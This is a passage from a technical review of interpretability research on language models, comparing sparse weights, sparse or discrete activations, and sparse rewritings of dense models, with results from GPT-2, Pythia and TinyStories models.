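| Complete an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The comparison is biased towards resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit in each pair was better. Even so, when they compared circuits found by four automatic methods, resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. For 100 persistent errors, they also restored some of the signals the circuits would have received in the intact model. This reversed 96 of the errors, which is good evidence that the altered inputs had contributed to them.

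In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could name the right person in a sentence, then searched for a second circuit with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each was right on every test sentence when the researchers set all the other edges to zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can contain several separate mechanisms for the same task. But because masks are so powerful, the search may instead have assembled at least one of the circuits from parts that do not normally work together. One of their own results also suggests this. Removing the first circuit left about 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, along with most of the rest of the model, but accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the second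 circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

### Removing parts in every combination

A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems in other work, suggested a stricter test than removing everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide the importance of parts that cancel each other. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score for "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a pruning procedure can discard them, but removing only one changes the score by 5, which shows that both matter.

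The commenter therefore recommended removing random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, or having an adversary choose the most damaging subset. A faithful circuit should give the right answer whichever subset is removed. The commenter added that this test would also prevent models from exploiting normalization, without the need to fix the scales.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this test to a dense language model with 67 million weights, which they had divided into thousands of simple pieces. Given "The princess lost", the intact model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They pruned the model once in the usual way and once with an adversary, then tested both results:

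| Treatment of the other pieces | 6 pieces kept (usual pruning) | 150 pieces kept (adversarial pruning) |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed in the most damaging way found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female, and others detect that "lost" often comes before a pronoun. They also give the right answer when "lady" replaces "princess". But they assign "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that the explanation is missing something. Braun and colleagues explain that the six pieces are enough to make "her" likely, but not to suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words. They believe the same problem probably affects much of the published work on circuits.

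The more faithful explanation is 25 times as large but still incomplete, since the adversary could lower its probability from 1.000 to 0.443. Braun and colleagues did not try to understand all 150 pieces. They also warn that an adversary can be too strict, because it may find combinations of unused parts whose random noise happens to add up. The commenter's remedy was to make the adversary choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't adapt to each one.

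Researchers can look for damaging inputs as well as damaging ablations. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, and two of the circuits failed to match it.

These results suggest that a faithful circuit in a weight-sparse model will often be larger than the one ordinary pruning finds. Faithful circuits in dense models should be larger too, so sparse models might keep their advantage, but the existing measurements are not enough to tell.

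### Asking when a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) avoided the problems of pruning by changing only one weight at a time. They chose a weight and looked for where in ordinary text changing it makes a difference, rather than choosing a task and looking for a circuit.

They set the weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text and recorded the passages where its predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description is a short Python function that can use the current token and up to eight tokens on either side. For example, one function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

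To test a description, they restored the weight only at the positions where the description holds, and then only at the positions where it does not. The following losses are made up but show how the scoring works:

| State of the weight | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact everywhere | 2.000 |
| Zero everywhere | 2.010 |
| Restored only where the description holds | 2.002 |
| Restored only where it does not hold | 2.009 |

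Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. Recovery is the share of this damage that disappears when the weight is present where the description holds:

recovery = 1 − (2.002 − 2.000)/0.010 = 0.8.

Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is present everywhere else:

inverse = 1 − (2.009 − 2.000)/0.010 = 0.1.

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Here these are 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75, so this weight counts.

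Recovery and inverse would always add up to 1 if a weight affected only the prediction at its own position. But attention carries the weight's effects to later positions, so the sum can differ from 1, and the score therefore uses both. Recovery can also exceed 1. One weight in a sparse model had a recovery of 1.22 for a description that picks out the word "as", so the model did better with the weight present only at "as" than with it present everywhere.

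A description must also hold at no more than half of all positions, because one like "almost any token" would otherwise pass easily by restoring the weight almost everywhere. Under this rule, a description that holds at random positions can't score much above 0.5. If it holds at 40% of positions, its recovery will be about 0.4 and its inverse about 0.6, for a score of 0.4.

### How many weights pass

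Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the method to the sparse Python model that OpenAI released, two of Drori's story models, and Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on varied text. They tested each description on text that the language model that wrote it had not seen. They then repeated the test on ten separate samples, because a weight with a tiny effect can pass once by luck.

In the sparse models, about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample. In Pythia only 47% did, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights came from the choice of text. The strict count includes a weight only if its score reaches 0.75 on unseen text and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get:

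| Model | Nonzero weights that pass the strict test |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The study's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12% to 31%, because it counts every weight whose description worked on unseen text, whether or not the score was reliable from sample to sample. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, also uses this looser standard and reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The stricter standard lowers all the percentages but increases the sparse models' relative advantage, because the dense models' descriptions were less reliable.

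Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, since they have the same number of layers and were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's share of interpretable weights is more than six times the other's. The Python model and Pythia differ in too many other ways for the gap between them to measure the effect of sparsity.

The percentages depend on the method. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used four language models to write the descriptions, the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points on the looser standard, and stronger models found more. But the order of the four models stayed the same, as it did when they changed the pass mark or the number of candidate descriptions.

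### What the descriptions explain

Examining a neuron's weights can reveal distinctions that are not apparent from its activations. One neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers. Of its nine nonzero incoming weights, some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its incoming weights raise its activation on these verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", which might otherwise activate it too.

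A description can fail because the method doesn't allow the right kind of rule. One weight in the circuit for closing strings makes the model less likely to end a string too early. When descriptions could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could refer back up to eight tokens, the best score was 0.83. The method still can't express rules such as "this word refers to a person", so some of the weights whose descriptions failed may have a simple description that it could not find.

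On the favourable reading, these results answer part of Drori's criticism. The test leaves the rest of the model in place, so a description can't succeed only because parts of the model have been given new functions. The descriptions also apply to ordinary text rather than one hand-written task. Sparse training therefore does seem to produce more weights with a definite, describable purpose, despite the flaws in the pruning procedure.

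The same table also supports a less favourable reading, because about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model, and 90% in the other sparse model, do not pass. Weights with a larger effect on the loss pass more often, so an explained weight probably matters more on average than an unexplained one, but a model could still depend on many weights with small individual effects acting together. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim correctly point out that most of a sparse model is interpretable if one counts the zero weights, which are the majority and need no explanation, but those weights contribute nothing to the computation.

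A successful description also identifies only when a weight matters. A reader who knows that a weight matters at "import" and "from" still doesn't know which predictions it changes there or how it combines with the neuron's other inputs. Testing one weight at a time can also make important weights look unimportant, because if two weights do the same job, removing either one may change almost nothing. The low rates for dense models are also for single weights, so they do not rule out that the neurons of such models are readable.

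## Does it help more to make activations sparse or discrete than weights?

Knowing a weight exactly is of little use without knowing what the units it connects represent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, compare a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to a reader who knows what its variables represent. Several groups have therefore restricted the activations instead of the weights, either by letting only a few units be active at a time or by limiting each unit to on or off.

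### Letting eight neurons be active at a time

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. The weights are ordinary real numbers, almost all of them nonzero. The only unusual step comes after the ReLU in each feed-forward layer:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the activations 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. The main model has 256 residual channels, 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8, so about one neuron in a thousand is active on each token. The set of inactive neurons can change from token to token, unlike the zero weights in the models of Gao and colleagues, which stayed in the same places for every input.

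Korznikov and colleagues measured how readable the neurons were by running an automated description test on 100 random neurons. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read the passages that activated a neuron most and wrote a description. Using only that description, it sorted 20 new passages into ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't, a task on which guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Score | 95% interval |
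|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The sparse model beats guessing by three and a half times as much as the dense model with the same loss. Little of the gain comes from extra width, since the dense model of equal width scored only 0.667.

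The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as verbs of planning, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story. Their published examples fit these concepts less well at low activations. One neuron is most active on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something very surprising: a big, long machine", but it is also active, at a tenth of its peak, on "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". The automated test includes few weak activations because it selects active passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. A score of 0.866 is therefore mainly evidence about strong activations.

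### Twelve neurons for one word

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons that could make this prediction with all other neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons preserved about 95% of the probability. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others represent a hungry character, and those in later layers promote "eat". When the researchers set a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" all became much less likely.

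They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer preserved at least 95% of the probability, with a median of 12. Only 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active on each token, so a ten-token prompt activates at most 400, which made the search easier. The circuits also leave out the attention heads.

Removing the circuits gave weaker results. Removing the 11 neurons in the circuit for "eat" reduced the word's probability to a fifth of its original value, while removing 11 random neurons hardly changed it. But for "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", and removing them left about 90% of the probability. In six of the 14 successful new searches, more than a fifth of the probability remained after the circuit was removed. The circuit evidently shows only one of the ways the model can predict these words. The search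 also sets unused neurons to zero and selects whichever neurons work, so Drori's objection to pruned circuits applies too.

### Squeezing sparse neurons into dense ones

The most informative experiment on why neurons become polysemantic replaced these readable neurons with unreadable ones. Korznikov and colleagues took the middle feed-forward layer, which has 8,192 sparse neurons, and trained a layer of 1,024 dense neurons to reproduce its outputs from the same inputs. The new layer had ordinary weights and no limit on how many neurons could be active. It copied the original fairly well, with a normalized error of 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy.

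They then measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was active. For example, if three dense neurons averaged 6, 3 and 1, their shares of the total would be 60%, 30% and 10%. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of a typical sparse neuron's total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's total.

One dense neuron mixed at least four unrelated functions. Its main sources were sparse neurons with separate functions: responding to "own" and promoting parts of the body, responding to "they" and promoting verbs, responding to "together" and promoting "again" or "in", and responding to "upon" and promoting expressions of time.

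A polysemantic neuron's weights are also partly a blend of the weights of simpler neurons. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the weights of its sparse sources in proportion to their shares. The cosine similarity between this average and the dense neuron's real weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the sources. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.)

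The dense neurons became polysemantic when a wide layer's computation had to fit into a narrow one. Both layers used the same kind of weights, so numerical precision did not contribute. Rounding the narrow layer's weights would not widen it, which is another reason to doubt that quantization alone could make neurons easier to understand.

A shortage of neurons doesn't explain all of the mixing. If each sparse neuron had moved to a single dense one, each dense neuron would have received only eight. The figure is closer to 150 because each sparse neuron spread over about 20 dense ones, and 20 × 8 = 160. The experiment also reduced the width and removed the limit on active neurons at the same time. A dense copy with all 8,192 neurons would have separated the two effects. The dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored low, which suggests that having enough neurons isn't sufficient for training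 to produce clear ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also report that sparse neurons that are often active together tend to share dense neurons. Their measure makes this partly unavoidable, because when two sparse neurons are active on the same token, every dense neuron active on that token counts towards both.

### Paying for sparsity with width

Limiting the active neurons makes a model worse at predicting text, but extra neurons can compensate. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and fitted the formula

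loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. To cancel this, M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3.

The main sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model that matched its loss, which had 1,024. At K = 8, doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 neurons per layer also raised the share of neurons that were almost never active from 3.5% to 22.9%.

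The loss in performance also depends on where the limit applies. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied TopK to the vectors that most layers pass on to the next, instead of to the neurons inside a layer. Their largest model had 24 layers and was trained on about 20 billion tokens of web text. It kept 64 of 2,048 values in all but the last two layers. Individual coordinates activated on a narrower range of tokens, but perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64.1% to 32.6%. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as "just a few points", which greatly understates the 31.5-point drop on ARC-Easy.

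*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a way to make activations extremely sparse with less computation. In each feed-forward layer, a small gating network selects a few neurons at a time from a very large pool, without first computing the activation of every neuron. These sparse models, with up to four billion parameters, predicted text better than models with dense feed-forward layers trained with the same amount of computation, but they needed many more parameters. There is less evidence on readability, and it comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Names tended to activate similar groups of neurons, as did pronouns and punctuation marks, but the groups most similar to the one for "wore" had no apparent connection with that word.

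### Softmax linear units

An earlier attempt to make activations sparser shows how a model can get around such a restriction. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with most going to the largest values. Multiplying each value by its share suppresses the smaller ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while one spread evenly, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should encourage the model to give each feature its own neuron.

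The researchers then examined 60 neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

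SoLU alone made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after it restored performance, but probably also let superposition back in. Normalization can enlarge a spread-out signal that SoLU has shrunk, much as it magnified the remaining signals in Drori's pruned models. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, its weak activations were much more often on unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result is consistent with small activations also representing other features.

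Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that ordinary neurons behave this way.

TopK partly prevents this. A neuron outside the top eight contributes exactly zero, which later rescaling cannot change. The eight remaining neurons can still carry extra information in how strongly they are active, unless activations are restricted to on or off.

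### Choosing from a list of codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, made a network's internal states discrete by giving a layer a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. The network replaces the layer's output vector with the sum of the k codes most similar to it. The codes contain real numbers, but each code is either in the sum or not. The researchers added codebooks to trained models and continued training them with the straight-through estimator, as in binary networks.

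This is a far tighter restriction than rounding the activations:

| What the layer passes on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 values of 16 bits | 16,384 |
| 1,024 values of 4 bits | 4,096 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 |

The first test used a task with known features. A made-up machine moved between 100 numbered states, and a small transformer learned to continue its sequences. Each of the transformer's feed-forward layers had 128 neurons, far fewer than the 686 valid combinations of a state and the next digit. With one code per position, codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping one state's code for another's in the feed-forward layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to the other state.

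The codes were clear, but only 63.65% of the transitions the model generated were valid, down from 96.77% without codebooks. With 128 codes per position, 95.82% were valid, but Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the one-code model.

They also added codebooks to the attention heads of a language model with 410 million parameters. With eight codes per head, its loss on Wikipedia text rose from 2.41 to 2.74, close to the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The codes were useful for controlling the model but sometimes harder to interpret. Activating the codes for football raised the share of the model's texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. But in a smaller model trained on stories, one code for fighting was active on the word "the" and not on "quarrel" next to it.

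### On-or-off features for existing models

Two later projects left the language model unchanged and made the features of an auxiliary network binary. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, did this with transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. They wanted to remove weak activations because a feature that seems to have a clear meaning when strongly active often responds to unrelated text when weakly active.

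The average binary feature scored better on an automated description test, but the binary transcoders reproduced the model less accurately. Some of their features had no apparent meaning and were active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no feature of the ordinary transcoder used for comparison was active on more than 10%.

A few such features can change the overall result. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while one feature scores 0.5 and is active on 50%. The plain average is 0.896, but the average weighted by how often each feature is active is 0.57. When Quirke and colleagues weighted their scores this way, binary features did slightly worse than continuous ones.

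They call their main result negative and suspect that polysemanticity can't be eliminated, only moved elsewhere. The evidence for this general conclusion is weak. In a single run on a larger model of 1.7 billion parameters, binary features did better even after weighting (0.801 against 0.658 on one test, and 0.702 against 0.670 on another). The transcoders were also trained to imitate a model that used activations of many sizes. A model trained with on-or-off activations from the start might organize its features differently.

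The scores can be too high. One binary feature's description, about the verb "search", got a perfect score, yet the feature was inactive on some uses of "search" and "searching". The test missed this because it randomly chose examples where the feature was inactive, and these seldom contained the word.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent overactive features directly. Their autoencoder has on-or-off hidden units, and its training penalizes units that carry too much information across a batch of text or that tend to switch on together. On two small Llama models, it avoided features that are active almost everywhere. In layer 11 of the smaller model, it found 3,882 features that had at least some success on a description test, compared with 2,540 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder, but its descriptions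 scored lower on average (0.360 against 0.440).

Cho and colleagues also tested features that can take more than two values. Going from one bit per feature to four reduced the reconstruction error by 40%, and the number of partly interpretable features fell from 3,882 to 2,029. They suggest that the one-bit version splits continuous properties, such as colour, into several on-or-off features. If so, a reader has simpler features to understand, but more of them. This explanation fits the bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues, where a single channel used three levels of activation to represent nesting depth.

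### Clear units or few connections

Sparse activations simplify a network's units but can leave them densely connected, whereas sparse weights reduce the number of connections. The hunger neuron in the model of Korznikov and colleagues has a clear meaning, but it reads from and writes to all 256 residual channels. Explaining why it is active on a particular word could require tracing hundreds of small contributions. With sparse weights, the four parts of Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit had only 41 connections between them, few enough to list. However, the units in circuits for harder tasks often had several functions.

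Making neurons easy to interpret also doesn't remove superposition from the rest of the network. A layer with 8,192 neurons writes in 8,192 directions to a residual stream with 256 channels, so many of them must overlap. This overlap alone can make two unrelated neurons appear connected. The problem may be manageable on a single token, where eight active neurons in one layer and eight in the next form only 64 pairs, but over all possible inputs the two layers have about 67 million pairs.

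On the narrower question of whether a unit has a short, accurate description, the best direct evidence so far is for limiting the number of active neurons. The comparable evidence for weight-sparse models is an informal impression that random nodes were "somewhat interpretable". Making activations discrete as well as sparse has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues combined sparse weights with a mild limit on activations.

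The published results don't show which restriction helps more. The 0.866 score for neuron descriptions, the circuit one sixteenth the size, and the 15% pass rate for individual weights measure different things, in models of different sizes trained on different text. Researchers could make a fairer comparison, because Drori's weight-sparse models were also trained on simple stories. They could run the description test on the neurons of Drori's models, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's single-weight test on the publicly available models of Korznikov and colleagues.

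## Can a dense model be explained through a sparse rewriting of it?

Training sparse models from scratch takes a lot of compute, and almost every language model in use is dense. Several groups have therefore tried to keep the dense model and rewrite its computation with fewer or clearer connections.

A sparse rewriting of a dense model can either rearrange the model's computation exactly or approximate it. An approximation may look simple because it leaves out the parts that were hard to explain.

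### Bridges to a sparse model

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this in the same paper as their weight-sparse models. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a "bridge" between the two before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts it back. A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual channels.

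The training has four goals:

- The sparse model should predict text well by itself.
- The bridges should convert each model's activations accurately into the other's.
- If the dense model processes the text up to some layer and the sparse model finishes, the predictions should match the dense model's.
- The predictions should also match if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

A four-layer model has eight attention and feed-forward layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide the work between the two models. Ideally, the training would cover all of them, but to save computation it covers only those that switch between the models once.

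If the bridges work, changing a readable channel in the sparse model should show how to change the dense model's behaviour. The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model with two sparse partners. The first test used a sparse channel that indicates whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. They measured the channel's difference between the two cases, converted it through the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply as they increased the size of the change.

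The other test concerned whether a model predicts a colon after `True`, as in Python's `while True:`, or a new line, as in `return True`. One sparse channel was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. Moving the dense model's activations in the matching direction made it more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the probability rose less steeply than in the first test.

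These tests suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark, and to some extent the need for a colon, along the directions that the bridges found. They don't show that it computes these properties the way the sparse model does. The training compares the two models only between layers, so different neurons could perform the computation inside each layer. A circuit in the sparse model is therefore an approximate account of the dense one, and finding it still requires training a sparse model. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

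### Writing out every direct connection

A more exact approach calculates how strongly each readable part of a model affects every other part. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) does this for a one-layer transformer that they trained at Anthropic. It has 2.9 million weights, 256 residual channels and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

Suppose the current token is "IN". The model adds a vector of 256 numbers for this token to the residual stream. Each possible next token has its own vector of 256 numbers, which the model uses to read that token's score from the stream. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives the direct effect of "IN" on that score, which is called a virtual weight. The model doesn't store this weight, but it behaves as if the weight connected the two tokens directly.

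The researchers calculated virtual weights for the whole model. They replaced its 1,024 neurons, which tend to be polysemantic, with 4,096 transcoder features. With 1,024 text positions and four attention heads, this gives the following numbers of connections:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to next-token score | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
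| Feature to next-token score | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to next-token score, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Attention between tokens or positions | 104.9 million |
| Total | about 331 million |

Most of these virtual weights depend on the same few numbers, so training cannot set each one separately. For example, suppose a model with two residual channels reads the score for "E" along the direction (1, 0), the score for "T" along (0, 1), and the score for "utions" along (0.8, 0.6). To make both "E" and "T" likely after "IN", it writes (1, 1). "E" and "T" each gain 1, but "utions" gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, even though no training example rewarded this.

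Turner and colleagues found the same thing in their trained model. The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. They call this an interference weight, their term for any virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Other parts of the model usually outweigh the interference. For example, the training text includes the capitalized word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where "E" follows "IN". The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the feed-forward layer scores "ATION" highest. But all three also score "E" fairly high, so "E" has the highest total.

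### Which connections matter?

To identify interference, the researchers measured two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If a virtual weight adds a to the score of one next token, and the model gives that token a probability of p, its effectiveness is approximately

½ a² p(1 − p),

averaged over a large amount of text. Adding 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.42. Adding 3 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives only 0.00045, because the token remains very unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is similarly about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

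Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the virtual weight is removed. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it worsens them. The weight to "utions" is harmful because it can only take probability away from tokens that do follow "IN".

The size of a virtual weight is an unreliable guide to its importance. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connect it to pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights connect it to Arabic script. Another feature is active on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from the position in the text, but inputs that arrive through attention almost exactly cancel them.

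Sorting by effectiveness works better. The most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones are a mix of helpful and harmful. The researchers then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss in nats. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
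|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves 17 for every weight in the original model. Keeping only 1%, or about one per original weight, seriously damages the model.

A better way of choosing which virtual weights to remove would help only to a limited extent. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Many of these contribute very little, but Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would still take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates don't account for how the effects of removing many weights at once might combine.

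The number of connections is thus an obstacle even without polysemantic neurons. A direct connection between two tokens has an obvious meaning, such as "IN makes T more likely", but nobody could read 8 million such statements, and this model has only one layer. Polysemanticity also remains a problem in several of the transcoder's features and probably in the attention heads.

The list might be shorter with different units. Turner and colleagues suggest that the model may follow rules about groups of tokens, such as "a token that ends a word is often followed by one that begins a word". If there are 1,000 tokens of each kind, expressing this rule takes a million virtual weights with direct connections, but 2,000 with one intermediate unit that means "a word has ended".

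The virtual weights between tokens are an exact rewriting. Those that involve features are less reliable, because the transcoder only approximates the feed-forward layer, and the rewritten model needs a correction term to match the original. Removing virtual weights adds more error. It also has no equivalent in the original model, where changing any stored weight would change many virtual weights at once.

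### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues add intermediate units to the weight matrices of existing models. They replace a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB.

Each column of A lists the inputs that one intermediate unit reads, and the matching row of B lists the outputs it writes to. An algorithm chooses A and B to minimize the average of

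‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the matrix's real inputs h, with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries. The limited connections therefore go towards reproducing what the matrix does on typical text.

One of the matrices the researchers replaced, in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, connects 3,072 neurons to 768 residual channels through about 2.4 million weights. They used 768 intermediate units. If A and B together have half as many nonzero entries as W, each unit has an average of 1,536 connections out of a possible 3,840. This version raised the model's loss by 0.0009 after fitting on only 16,384 tokens. A version with a quarter as many nonzero entries raised it by 0.008. They also replaced one matrix in each of four Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, where 2,048 tokens were enough to keep the loss unchanged.

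To find circuits, they ranked the units by their estimated contribution to a task, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. On the four GPT-2 tasks, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from a transcoder or a form of parameter decomposition (described below) with about the same loss before pruning.

In one version of the paper's test, which sets removed units to zero, the sparser factorization needed 12,303 connections to retain full performance at naming a later year, and a transcoder needed 184,320. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 connections, so the transcoder used 48 features. The factorization used about 16 intermediate units, if they were of average size. It therefore needed 15 times fewer connections because it used roughly a third as many units, each with a fifth as many connections. The comparison somewhat favours the factorization,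 which had a higher loss than the transcoder.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether intermediate units alone would make the circuits smaller. They split the same GPT-2 matrix into two dense matrices, once using a standard method and once using random directions. These versions introduced no error but needed more connections than the sparse version, so the sparse connections do make the circuits smaller.

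Being smaller does not yet make this rewriting readable. It has 12,303 edges in a single matrix, while the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues had nine in a whole model. Its intermediate units also read from GPT-2's original neurons, many of which are polysemantic, and write to the model's original residual channels.

The direct evidence of what units mean covers only six, all ranked highly for the later-year task. The researchers had a language model describe the passages that activated each one most. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. But the passages came from 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and most of the published examples are about lobsters, so the descriptions may not hold for other text.

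### Replacing every matrix

Small errors accumulate when the method replaces a whole model. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, using about 27 million nonzero entries in place of 85 million weights. The resulting model had a loss of 3.90. Training these entries on ordinary text, without adding connections, reduced the loss to 3.44.

A sparse model of the same size that they trained from scratch reached 3.45. The factorization used 20.6 million tokens, not counting the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2. That is less than 1% of the 2.9 billion tokens used to train the sparse model from scratch. However, the model trained from scratch had completed less than 60% of its planned training, and nearly a third of its weights were nonzero, far more than in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. The result therefore shows that converting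 an existing model can save a lot of computation, but not that it produces circuits as clear as those in Gao and colleagues' models.

The extra training also makes the factorized model weaker evidence of how GPT-2 works. This training optimized the factorized model to predict text well rather than to match GPT-2's predictions, so some of the improvement could come from computations that GPT-2 does not use.

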